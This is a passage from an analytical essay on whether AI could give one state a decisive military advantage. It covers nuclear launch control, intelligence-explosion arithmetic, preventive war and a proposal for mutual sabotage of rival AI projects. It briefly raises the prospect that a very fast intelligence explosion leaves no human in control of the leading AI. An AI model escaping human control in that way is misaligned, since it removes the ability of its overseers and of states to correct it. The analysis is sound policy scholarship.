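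AI may also prevent mistakes. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm without being certain. He was right, because the computer had mistaken sunlight on clouds for rocket engines. Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* treats this as proof that people must have at least a minute to think. But better software might have recognised the sunlight. It might also prevent mistakes that people make in a hurry. In January 2020 an Iranian air-defence crew, expecting an American attack, mistook an airliner for a cruise missile and shot it down, killing all 176 people aboard. A program that could reliably recognise airliners would have saved them. Engineers can train such a program on millions of flights, but they have no recordings of a real nuclear attack,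 so nobody can be sure how well a warning system would recognise one.

### Keeping humans in charge of nuclear launch

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues list the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. The list omits North Korea and Israel, which does not admit to having nuclear weapons. The American, British and French governments made their commitment jointly in 2022. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed the principle at a meeting in Peru in November 2024.

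These are statements of policy, and no inspectors or penalties enforce them. They are probably sincere, since few leaders would want a machine to make this decision for them. A leader who expects to die in a surprise attack might be an exception. Late in the Cold War the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders if its leaders had been killed, though officers in a bunker still had to take part.

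The promises also leave out much of the path to a launch. RAND (2020) noted that an AI with no connection to the launchers could still advise people on escalation. It also described a Russian nuclear-armed underwater drone, then called Status-6, that would cross an ocean at perhaps 100 kilometres an hour and evade defences on its own. A person would order the launch, but the drone would then travel for two or three days, and communicating with it underwater would be difficult. The joint commitment of 2022 goes further than most because it covers the actions that inform a nuclear decision as well as those that carry it out. None of the pledges applies to conventional drones. A president could keep every pledge and still have only minutes to decide, using warnings sorted by software, in a crisis started by two uncrewed boats.

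## Could one side win outright?

Neither government would choose a flash war, but one might choose to use a lead in AI to defeat or subdue every rival. Writers on the subject call a lead that large a decisive advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In a passage that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote, he described an advantage sufficient for "complete world domination".

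### The argument, link by link

The argument that one side could gain a decisive advantage has five steps. First, AI speeds up AI research. Second, this turns a small lead in time into a large lead in ability. Third, the leader uses that ability to invent new weapons. Fourth, increasingly automated factories build them in huge numbers. Fifth, the weapons make the rival's nuclear deterrent useless, so the rival must submit or lose.

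Aschenbrenner (2024), in *The Free World Must Prevail*, makes the most forceful case that one side could win outright. A former OpenAI researcher, he expects billions of automated scientists to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition's technology was twenty to thirty years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if progress were very fast.

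Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang wrote that the only state with superintelligence might overwhelm others as the conquistadors did the Aztecs, a comparison quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). MacAskill and Moorhouse are more cautious in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They think a century of technological progress in a decade is likely once AI can replace human researchers, and they treat domination by one country as one of several dangers that could follow.

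An argument with five steps is less certain than any single step. If each step had an 80% chance of being right, given that the earlier ones were, the whole argument would have about a 33% chance of being right. The odds would improve if fewer steps were needed. Aschenbrenner suggests that superhuman hacking alone might shut down a rival's forces, which would make the factories unnecessary.

### What a six-month lead is worth

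Suppose two countries are six months apart, and AI research in the leading one suddenly runs ten times as fast. The other country reaches the same point six months later and speeds up in the same way. The table counts progress in years at the old pace, starting from the leader's position when it speeds up.

| Months since the leader sped up | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 years |
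| 3 | 2.5 | −0.25 | 2.75 years |
| 6 | 5 | 0 | 5 years |
| 12 | 10 | 5 | 5 years |

The six-month lead has become five years of progress, although the follower is still only six months behind on the calendar. If the leader runs out of improvements at month 12, the follower catches up at month 18. The leader would therefore have only about six months to use its full advantage.

A five-year lead is also much smaller than the coalition's lead in the Gulf War. For a six-month head start to become a lead of twenty or thirty years, research would have to run forty to sixty times as fast as it does now. At ten times the current pace, the leader would have to start two or three years ahead. A five-year lead seldom decides a war by itself, and many air forces still fly the F-16, which first flew in 1974.

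The leader's relative lead would keep growing if the growth rate kept rising. MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example of two economies that follow the same growth curve, with one a unit of time ahead. If both grow exponentially, as e^t, the leader is always about 2.7 times as large. If both grow as e^(t²), which has a rising growth rate, the leader is about 20 times as large at time 1 and about 150 times as large at time 2. So the value of a lead depends heavily on the shape of the curve, which nobody knows in advance.

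### Can research speed up that much?

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion". A machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work would also surpass them at designing machines, so each machine could build a better successor. AI coding agents already provide a modest version of this feedback, and Rendall and colleagues describe their role in building new AI as crucial. How far the feedback can go is disputed.

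MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that getting a century of progress in a decade would require total research effort to grow roughly 600-fold over the decade, because researchers duplicate each other's work and new ideas become harder to find. The world's effective number of researchers rose about twentyfold between 1930 and 2020, yet technology did not advance any faster. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The computing used to train leading models, by contrast, had grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, and better methods had cut the computing needed for a given result about threefold a year. The pair's cautious scenario for AI gives a ten-million-fold increase in research effort, which leaves a large margin for error.

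Much of that margin disappears if experiments are the bottleneck. In a footnote, they consider a world where more researchers help only a little because most experiments have to run one after another. The same ten-million-fold increase then raises productivity by 19.6% a year, while a century of progress in a decade requires about 15%. That figure doesn't account for ideas becoming harder to find, and they concede that the case "no longer seems clear". The bottleneck would slow weapons research more than mathematics, since engineers have to fire missiles and sink test submarines to learn whether their designs work.

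*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) examines the most extreme forecasts, in which AI's ability heads towards infinity by a fixed date. Many of them come from equations that treat improvement as continuous. In practice, an AI system has to finish building its successor before the successor can start work, and Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. He proves that ability can grow without limit by a fixed date only if generation times shrink so quickly that an endless series of them adds up to a finite total.

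He illustrates this with a model by Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher. Suppose AIs doing research take two years to double the speed of computers. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. After four years their speed is infinite. Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, because someone has to make the new chips. Speed is then 32 times its starting level after four years and 512 times after five. A rival six months behind would be two doublings behind, with a quarter of the leader's speed, which is a bad position but not a hopeless one.

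Ord thinks a lower limit of this kind is likely. Designing a new generation of chipmaking machines takes decades, improving how models are trained takes months, and only minor changes, such as rewriting the software around a model, take seconds. He expects growth to speed up for a while, settle at a faster steady rate and eventually level off. He also warns that a tenfold speed-up would be dangerous even without runaway growth, partly because it would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind.

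No government could be sure which kind of growth it was seeing. Ord shows that gains of 10%, 20% and 30% in a model's ability over successive months would not be enough to tell whether growth was heading for a runaway. There is good evidence that AI speeds up AI research, but a tenfold speed-up across military technology is a projection. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a very fast intelligence explosion might leave no human in control of the leading AI, in which case no state would have won.

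### Keeping the lead

In 2024 Aschenbrenner judged the best Chinese models comparable to those of second-tier American companies. The research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. In late 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind. These comparisons cover only released models. The leading American companies have stronger models they haven't released, and outsiders know even less about Chinese developers' unreleased models.

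In AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that even gradual progress in AI could give one side a decisive advantage. He also summarised a common objection, that large jumps in technology are rare and one project is unlikely to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined. On this view, AI should spread among many competitors through trade and theft, as the Industrial Revolution did, and weaker countries could form coalitions against the leader. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that dominance depends on the size of the lead. If AI advances through numbered levels, a state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but have little power over one at level 29.

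Followers have several ways to stay close:

- *Theft.* In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote that AI companies were generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of security, where only level 5 would stop a determined major power. Aschenbrenner agrees that China could steal American methods or whole models, and fears it might then overtake the United States by taking less care.
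- *Copying through ordinary access.* A company can train its own model on the answers of a rival's, a method called distillation. This is usually much cheaper than making the same discoveries.
- *Open release.* Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, so American companies can also build on Chinese work.

These methods have kept leads short while companies have been eager to sell access to their newest models. A company in the middle of an intelligence explosion might stop selling that access, and followers would have to rely on theft and their own research.

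Stealing the leader's best model might not make the two sides equal for long. Suppose the thief has only a third of the leader's computing power. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress. On their figures, a third of the research effort gives about 44% of the speed. If the leader is advancing at ten times the old pace, the thief advances at 4.4 times that pace, and within six months it is again behind by what would have been 2.8 years of progress at the old pace. A large advantage in chips is therefore harder to steal than a large advantage in software, and recent experience is little guide to how long an advantage in chips would last.

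### From designs to weapons

The side leading in AI would still have to build the weapons it designs. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that power stations and advanced factories usually take one to three years to build. Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, one of the fastest, took ten months, so a six-month lead could end before the first new factory opened.

They expect this to change if robots can do nearly all the work in mines, factories and building sites, because factories could then produce more factories without waiting for human workers. In one example, automated factories would take two years to build as many new ones if they all worked on it, but only three quarters do at any time, so their number doubles about every two and a half years. In another, a robot costs $100,000 and does work worth $250,000 a year, so it can pay for a second robot in about six months. A six-month lead would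 be worth much more in the second example than in the first.

| Time for the leader's industry to double | Output compared with a rival six months behind |
|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 1.15 times |
| 6 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |

Current construction methods support only the first row. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that much faster growth is possible, noting that a population of fruit flies can double its total weight in less than a week. This shows that complicated machines can copy themselves quickly, but it gives little guidance on how to build a missile factory. In 2025 they also compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person.

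The country with the best models might not have the best factories. Aschenbrenner points out that in about a decade China added as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. If China stole an American design for a new drone, it might be the first to build a million of them.

Military uses of software depend less on factories. An army could improve the targeting of missiles it already owns, or break into an enemy's networks, without manufacturing anything new. These are the most likely ways for a short lead to matter in war. The idea that robots could build a huge arsenal within months of a breakthrough is conjecture.

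### Who can use a new weapon?

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that the inventor of a weapon is often not the one who gains most from it, because armed forces need money to buy an innovation and must also change how they are organised to use it. Rich states benefit from expensive innovations that fit existing habits, while younger or more flexible organisations benefit from cheap ones that require people to work in new ways. In the second case, a leading power may fall behind.

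Aircraft carriers required both. Britain had the first carrier with a full-length flight deck, HMS Argus, in 1918. But the Royal Air Force controlled the navy's aircraft for most of the next two decades, and British admirals still thought of battleships as their main weapon. The American and Japanese navies trained aviators for senior command and practised attacking with several carriers together. By 1941 they were ahead of the British in carrier warfare.

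Horowitz applied the theory to AI in a 2018 article, "Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power". He expected AI that armed forces can adopt from civilian use to spread quickly, which would keep early leads short. The leader could stay ahead for longer if military AI needs special development. Since copying software costs little, the theory suggests that a military's ability to reorganise will often matter more than money.

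On this measure, neither great power looks certain to benefit. For *Peace Disease*, a CSIS report on China's military, Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) interviewed officers and officials from six countries and territories that deal with Chinese forces. They found that China was improving in almost every area, but that its units divide authority between a military commander and a political commissar, which could slow decisions in combat. Purges have removed many senior commanders, and Chinese forces might struggle to hit targets they had not planned for. Corruption has also led to defective equipment, false training certificates and invented maintenance records. Software that plans a war from such records would send unready units into combat. The report deliberately looks for weaknesses, and many of its interviewees come from countries that might have to fight China, so it is better evidence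 that these problems exist than of how serious they are.

The United States has fought a war more recently and has used AI in combat, but its trouble with Replicator suggests that it too struggles to adopt new weapons quickly.

Aschenbrenner's main example, the Gulf War, may also have depended on the two sides' skill. In "Victory Misunderstood" (1996), the military analyst Stephen Biddle noted that US Marines in the war had older M60 tanks and still suffered very few losses. He concluded that better technology was so effective because Iraqi troops made basic mistakes, such as failing to dig proper fighting positions or post sentries in front of them. The same technological lead might have been much less effective against a competent enemy.

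A superintelligent adviser might shorten these delays by designing better training and organisation. A force made up mostly of machines could learn new tactics through a software update. But a government would first have to buy that force, disband older units and trust the new one in battle. All of these steps involve people whose careers and budgets depend on the decision. The historical evidence for expecting delay is strong, but it all comes from organisations run by humans.

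### Could a first strike destroy every launcher?

Iraq had no nuclear weapons in 1991, and the political scientist James Fearon argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that this is the main flaw in the case for a decisive advantage. North Korea has a tiny economy and about 7% of the population of the United States, and before 1945 a country like that could not have held out alone against a great power. With nuclear weapons, it can deter an invasion by a country that has thousands more warheads, because it may be able to destroy a few cities before it loses. To remove that protection, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all the weapons before launch, stop them in flight, or prevent anyone from giving the order to fire.

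An attacker must be very reliable to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear launchers before they fire. If the target has 100 launchers and each attack succeeds or fails independently, an attacker with a 95% chance of destroying each launcher has a 0.6% chance of destroying them all. At 99% per launcher, the chance rises to 37%, and even at 99.9% there is nearly a one-in-ten chance that at least one survives. That survivor might be a submarine, and an American missile submarine can carry twenty missiles, each with several warheads.

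AI could help to find submarines by combining faint sounds and other weak signals from thousands of sensors. Aschenbrenner expects this to locate even the quietest submarines. But radar and light hardly penetrate seawater, so an attacker would have to put those sensors in the ocean and keep them working. A day after being sighted, a submarine moving at 10 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area of about 180,000 square kilometres. The attacker would therefore have to track every submarine continuously, then strike them all at nearly the same time.

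Jones and colleagues call submarine warfare, including the hunt for enemy submarines, an "Achilles' heel" of the Chinese navy, so China is far from being able to threaten the American fleet in this way. The United States is much better at submarine warfare, and China has only a handful of missile submarines. But much of China's deterrent is on land, in silos and on trucks that can hide in tunnels.

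Fearon adds that nobody could test such an attack in advance. Thousands of steps would have to go right on the first attempt, and a leader would have to rely on a computer's estimate of the odds. States have used untested weapons before, as when the United States dropped a type of bomb on Hiroshima that nobody had ever exploded. But if that bomb had failed, the United States would have lost only the bomb, while a country whose first strike failed could lose its largest cities.

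*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula that shows how strongly this should discourage an attacker. A first strike breaks even when its prize, V, equals (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where π is the chance of success, D is the harm from retaliation and I is the cost of the attack. If I is negligible, a strike with a 90% chance of success is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds 11% of the harm from retaliation. At 99%, the prize must still exceed 1% of that harm, and few disputes have that much at stake. The paper argues that this restraint is missing from a race to AGI because its model assumes that the winner would dominate completely, leaving no retaliation to fear. Fearon disputes that assumption.

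### Missile defence and hacking

The attacker might try to shoot down the missiles that survive its first strike. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a truly effective defence would make a first strike possible even if the strike missed some launchers. As an early sign of what better sensors could do, Aschenbrenner cites Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when defenders reportedly stopped 99% of about 300 missiles, though many of these were actually slow drones. When Iran fired about 180 ballistic missiles in October 2024, around thirty hit a single air base.

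Nuclear weapons leave much less room for error. A defence that stops 99% of 1,000 warheads lets ten through, enough to destroy ten cities. If each warhead travels with nine convincing decoys, the defender must deal with 10,000 objects. Aschenbrenner imagines robot factories making thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. The United States currently has 44 interceptors designed to hit intercontinental missiles in the middle of their flight.

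Rivals can also change how they deliver their weapons. Fearon lists missiles that turn unpredictably, weapons that travel partly through orbit, and Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo. A country worried about its submarines could keep them in a large lake, out of reach of an enemy navy. In the most extreme case, a rival could smuggle small nuclear weapons into the attacker's cities. Fearon points out that governments fail to stop drug smuggling, and that Ukraine secretly moved attack drones deep into Russia in 2025.

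Hacking is different because one attack might disable many weapons at once. The earlier calculation assumed that each launcher succeeds or fails independently, so 100 launchers gave much more protection than one. If all of them depend on the same computer network, a single flaw could stop them all. Fearon suggests disconnecting nuclear systems from other networks, although this is not a perfect defence. Around 2010, the Stuxnet worm reached computers with no internet connection, probably on a USB drive, and damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges.

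A network failure might also be brief. Fearon notes that an attacker who cut communications would still have to destroy the weapons before the other side restored contact. States can prepare simple backups too. British missile submarines carry a handwritten letter from the prime minister with instructions for the captain if the government has been destroyed. Fearon suggests sending messages with printed tables of random codes. No computer, however intelligent, can break a code that is truly random, as long as the message and used only once, but spies could still steal the tables.

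### Would superintelligence defeat the countermeasures?

Aschenbrenner replies that this list covers only methods people have already thought of. He imagines millions of mouse-sized drones slipping into enemy territory to find and sabotage nuclear forces, and he expects superintelligence to discover methods that nobody can yet describe. On this view, a general who relies on decoys today is preparing only for familiar kinds of attack.

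Fearon compares such arguments to Calvinball, a comic-strip game in which players make up the rules as they go. If superintelligence can do anything that physics allows, no defence is worth discussing, so he looks for things it could not do. It could not know which target a general had picked by tossing a coin in private, or reliably predict a complicated event that has never happened before. Fearon admits that he would have no answer if it could control the minds of enemy leaders, but says nuclear weapons would then be among the lesser worries. He also cites Edward Geist, who argues that finding every hidden launcher among enough decoys is too hard a calculation for any computer.

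These limits do not prove that deterrence would survive. An attacker doesn't need to predict a coin toss if its sensors can see the launcher afterwards. Geist's argument also depends on the number of decoys and how realistic they are. But the unknown inventions Aschenbrenner appeals to are not evidence for his conclusion either, and the side that is behind would have its own AI to help it hide.

Time is a more serious problem for Fearon's argument. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that the United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and does not expect to finish it until 2031. Even modest changes to warheads usually take a decade. If research ran ten times as fast, a leader could make a hundred years of progress on new ways to attack while its rival replaced one kind of weapon.

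Some countermeasures are much faster. A state can send more submarines to sea and move its mobile launchers within days, and it can build crude decoys within months. It could also prepare to fire as soon as it detected an attack, or let junior officers launch without orders. These last two steps would protect deterrence but make accidental nuclear war more likely. Fearon claims that restoring a deterrent would be possible, though he accepts that it could be costly and dangerous.

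His argument is the stronger one if the lead is a matter of months, since the attacker would also need time to build sensors, drones and interceptors. If the lead is several years and research runs at ten times its present pace, nobody can say with much confidence who would be right. The link between superintelligence and a useless nuclear deterrent is therefore the most speculative of the five, and complete victory depends on it most.

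### Winning less than everything

A state could gain much from AI without being able to disarm its rivals. Fearon thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Nuclear threats are less believable when the territory at stake is not vital to the country making them. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent, so an advantage in AI would matter most in disputes that both sides care about roughly equally.

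MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a slower route that needs no war. The first country to build industry in space could use energy and materials that no one else could reach to grow its economy until it was far larger than all the others combined. Its rivals might still be safe from invasion but have little influence over anything beyond their own borders.

The nearest precedent for a technological monopoly is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. The United States also had the world's largest economy and an industry undamaged by the war. Yet it did not stop the Soviet Union from taking control of Eastern Europe or blockading West Berlin in 1948, partly because it had only 13 bombs in 1947 and about 50 a year later, the Soviet army in Europe was large, and American leaders and voters were reluctant to start another war. Spies such as Klaus Fuchs also helped shorten the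 monopoly. A state with superintelligence might build its weapons faster and guard its secrets better, but its leaders would still have to decide what they were willing to do to the rest of the world.

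## Would a state that feared losing attack first?

Leaders who expect a rival to gain a decisive advantage might not wait to learn how the rival would use it. They could order a preventive attack, which a state makes now because it expects to be weaker later. The rival could try to avert the attack by promising not to abuse its lead, but nobody could enforce that promise.

### Promises that no one can enforce

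War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments should nearly always be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), James Fearon asked why they sometimes fail. One reason he gave is that a rising state cannot bind itself to a settlement. It may sincerely offer to share whatever the two sides dispute, but once it is stronger it can demand more, and no court will enforce the old terms. The other state can foresee this and may prefer to fight while its chances are still fair.

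Suppose the dispute is worth 1 in total, counting all the years to come. A tenth of that value comes before the balance of power shifts, and the rest comes after. The declining state has a 0.5 chance of winning a war now but only a 0.1 chance after the shift. A war does it damage worth 0.1 and settles the dispute for good.

For the declining state, fighting now is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. If it waits, the most its rival can offer before the shift is everything in dispute, which is worth 0.1. After the shift, the rival need only leave it about as much as it could win by fighting, which is a tenth of the remaining 0.9, or 0.09. Waiting is therefore worth at most 0.19, less than half as much as war. Both sides would prefer a permanent equal split, worth 0.5 to each, but the rising state would have a strong incentive to break the deal later.

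| Situation | Fighting now | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| War costs 0.1, and the chance of winning falls to 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.19 |
| War costs 0.5, and the chance of winning falls to 0.1 | 0 | 0.19 |
| War costs 0.1, and the chance of winning falls only to 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.46 |

Nuclear weapons increase the losses a state can expect from war. If the harm from a nuclear war would be ten times what the dispute is worth, a 2% chance of one is roughly enough to make waiting the better choice in the top row. Nuclear weapons also give a state less reason to fear the future, because a state that can still retaliate loses less when its other forces fall behind.

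Both effects depend on what leaders believe about AI. A government that believed superintelligence would make its nuclear weapons useless would expect its prospects to collapse after all. It might also think that losing the dispute would be nearly as bad as nuclear war. If nuclear war were only twice as bad, the same calculation would justify accepting a risk of about 10%.

In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), the political scientist Dale Copeland argued that strong states start major wars when they expect a deep and lasting decline. One of his main cases is Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared that Russia would be too strong to fight once it finished expanding its army in about 1917. Historians disagree about how much this fear explains the war. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's seemingly harmless research.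 But citing Copeland, they add that either might risk war to avoid a decisive disadvantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President Kennedy did accept a danger of nuclear war, though he chose a naval blockade over the air strikes that several advisers wanted.

AI could conceivably make promises easier to enforce. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* suggests that the United States could train its AI never to help overthrow a foreign government, and to block anyone from building an AI without that rule. Delaney doubts that Americans would accept such a strict limit on themselves. China would also need to confirm that the rule was there and that nobody could remove it, which would mean inspecting the United States' most secret software.

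### What would tempt a government to strike?

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for RAND, Burdette and Demelash (2025) applied this kind of reasoning to AGI. They concluded that war was unlikely in absolute terms, and that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

A state with a monopoly on AGI is already winning, but it may have more reason to attack than a state that wants to prevent the first AGI. It would be attacking a weaker opponent, and it would know from experience what AGI can do. The other state would have to attack a stronger opponent on the basis of a forecast.

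The later version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, sets out four variables that affect whether a state would attack first. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes them in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*. The example above includes two of them, which are how large and fast the expected shift in power is and how much the attacker would lose by attacking. The third is whether an attack would work. If a strike has only a one-in-three chance of stopping the rival's project, a government has much less reason to accept those losses. The fourth is whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable, because a government that expects its rival to leave it alone can tolerate falling behind.

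The danger of a first attack is greatest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth, a decisive military advantage and a lasting benefit to whoever gets it first. Clark sees a dilemma here for people who advise governments, because officials who learn how powerful AI may become will be better prepared for it but will also have more reason to attack. RAND's exercises on how the US government should respond to AGI give this some support. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who expected the first AGI to bring a large advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures.

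Few leaders now seem to hold these beliefs firmly enough to act on them. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes preventive war less likely even if it makes other dangers worse. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that Chinese experts mostly see a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. These views could change quickly if one country made a sudden leap in AI.

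### What states did about nuclear programmes

On 7 June 1981 Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Israel feared would help Iraq make nuclear weapons. Israel struck before the reactor began operating, partly because bombing it later could have spread radioactive material over the city. Israel lost no aircraft, and Iraq never rebuilt the reactor.

The strike may still have failed in its larger purpose. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi sources, argued in "Revisiting Osirak" (2011) that Iraq had no firm plan to build a bomb at the time, and that the attack led Saddam Hussein to start a secret programme in earnest. Foreign intelligence agencies missed much of it until inspectors entered Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Israel fared better after attacking a secret Syrian reactor in 2007, since Syria neither retaliated nor rebuilt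 it.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists other precedents for sabotage, against the nuclear programmes of Nazi Germany, Iran and North Korea. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos wrecked equipment at a plant that supplied Germany with heavy water for nuclear research. The plant was running again within months, so the Allies bombed it, and saboteurs later sank a ferry carrying the remaining stock. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and eight months later they were at war with Iran.

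Some American officers wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had many nuclear weapons. NSC-68, a government policy paper from 1950, rejected the idea. It judged that atomic bombing alone would probably not make the Soviet Union surrender, that the Soviet army could still overrun most of Europe and Asia, and that many Americans would find an unprovoked attack repugnant.

China's programme looked like an easier target. In July 1963 Kennedy had an envoy sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about joint action against it, but Khrushchev showed no interest. A State Department study argued that a Chinese bomb would change little, that a strike would only delay it, and that the United States might not know where all the facilities were. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation, and China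 tested one the following month.

Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when other states bombed their facilities, and none of them could threaten the attacker's survival. The United States and China can each destroy the other's cities, so history supports Burdette and Demelash's view that a preventive war between the two countries is unlikely. Covert sabotage is harder to rule out, because states have used it repeatedly. No nuclear power has yet believed that its deterrent was about to fail, so history can't show what a government would do in that case.

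### Using the threat of sabotage to keep the peace

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that the temptation to attack a rival's AI project could serve as a deterrent. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Schmidt is a former head of Google; and Wang at the time ran Scale AI, which supplies data for training models. On their account, any state that tries to gain a monopoly on superintelligence must expect its rivals to wreck the project, and a state that believes this will not try. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

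The rival states would start with the mildest measures and go further only if those failed.

| Step | Purpose | What it needs in order to work |
|---|---|---|
| Spying | Learn how close the rival is | Access to the developer, and people who can judge what its models could do |
| Covert sabotage | Spoil a training run, corrupt a model or cut cables | Damage that the developer cannot find and repair quickly |
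| Open cyberattack | Shut down data centres or their power supply | A weakness that many different machines share |
| Strikes on data centres | Destroy the chips | Knowledge of where they are, weapons that can reach them and a willingness to risk war |
| Attacks on other targets | Punish the rival until it stops | A rival that gives way instead of hitting back |

Delaney adds more extreme possibilities, such as assassinating leading researchers or exploding a nuclear weapon high above a country to ruin electronics across it. Even ordinary strikes would be hard to keep limited. China's intercontinental missiles carry nuclear warheads, so American officers who saw one coming could not safely assume it was aimed only at a data centre.

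The proposal resembles Cold War deterrence less than its name suggests. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas here it threatens to act before a rival finishes its AI project. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept this difference and compare their approach to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They see their approach as a way to gain some years in which states could agree on inspections.

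### Could the saboteurs find everything?

Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller argued that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a developer could also put data centres underground or split training between many sites.

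Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the most advanced models need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that they would be hard to bury. Hiding or protecting them would take money and time away from research, so a state that tried it might fall behind anyway.

This is a good answer for the largest training runs, whose chips have to exchange data constantly. It is weaker for AI research without human researchers, the activity Hendrycks most wants to prevent. Each copy of a trained model can work on a different problem, so the copies need many chips, but the chips do not all have to be in one place. By the time a rival was sure that such research had begun, it might be harder to stop than the training had been.

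### Where is the line?

A nuclear attack is easy to recognise, but AI improves in small steps. If AI systems did 40% of a company's research this month and 42% the next, no single month's progress would clearly justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem", because a state can reach its goal through steps that are each too small for anyone to fight over.

Hendrycks and Khoja think a vague line can still deter. American officials have never specified which cyberattacks on the US power grid would bring nuclear retaliation, yet no state has taken the grid down. This is only modest evidence that vague lines work, because an enemy gains little from causing a blackout in peacetime, while a state close to superintelligence might expect to gain a lot by crossing one.

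In *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis objects that fully automated research is too late a point to draw the line, because superintelligence might follow in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years. To watch for automated research, a state would need good information from inside the rival's companies. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that such information is harder to get than the proposal assumes.

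The proposal's supporters hope the threat of sabotage would persuade rivals to accept inspections. Abecassis considers this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish what it can't detect without those inspections. He would rather draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or building large data centres, which outsiders can observe. That would make the threat more credible, but governments would find this line much harder to accept because it would mean giving up many civilian benefits of AI.

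### How much time would sabotage buy?

Developers measure a model's performance throughout training and regularly save copies. If they notice that someone has corrupted the model, Abecassis writes, they can return to the last good copy. Sabotage that took two weeks to discover might set them back little more than two weeks. Even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In war games that Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects but didn't stop them.

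A delay can still matter when the lead is short. If sabotage cut the speed of an American project by a third, twelve months of work would take eighteen. The six-month delay would nearly cancel the American lead, since Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average. But if American sabotage slowed the Chinese project equally, China would be no closer to catching up.

A state that wanted superintelligence badly might also have no reason to give in. Rehman and his colleagues observe that stopping voluntarily would be about as bad for it as losing the project to sabotage, so it may as well keep going and hope to survive the attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage is useful even against such a state, because the state must spend heavily on protection and its refusal to negotiate reveals its intentions.

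### Would the threat cause the war?

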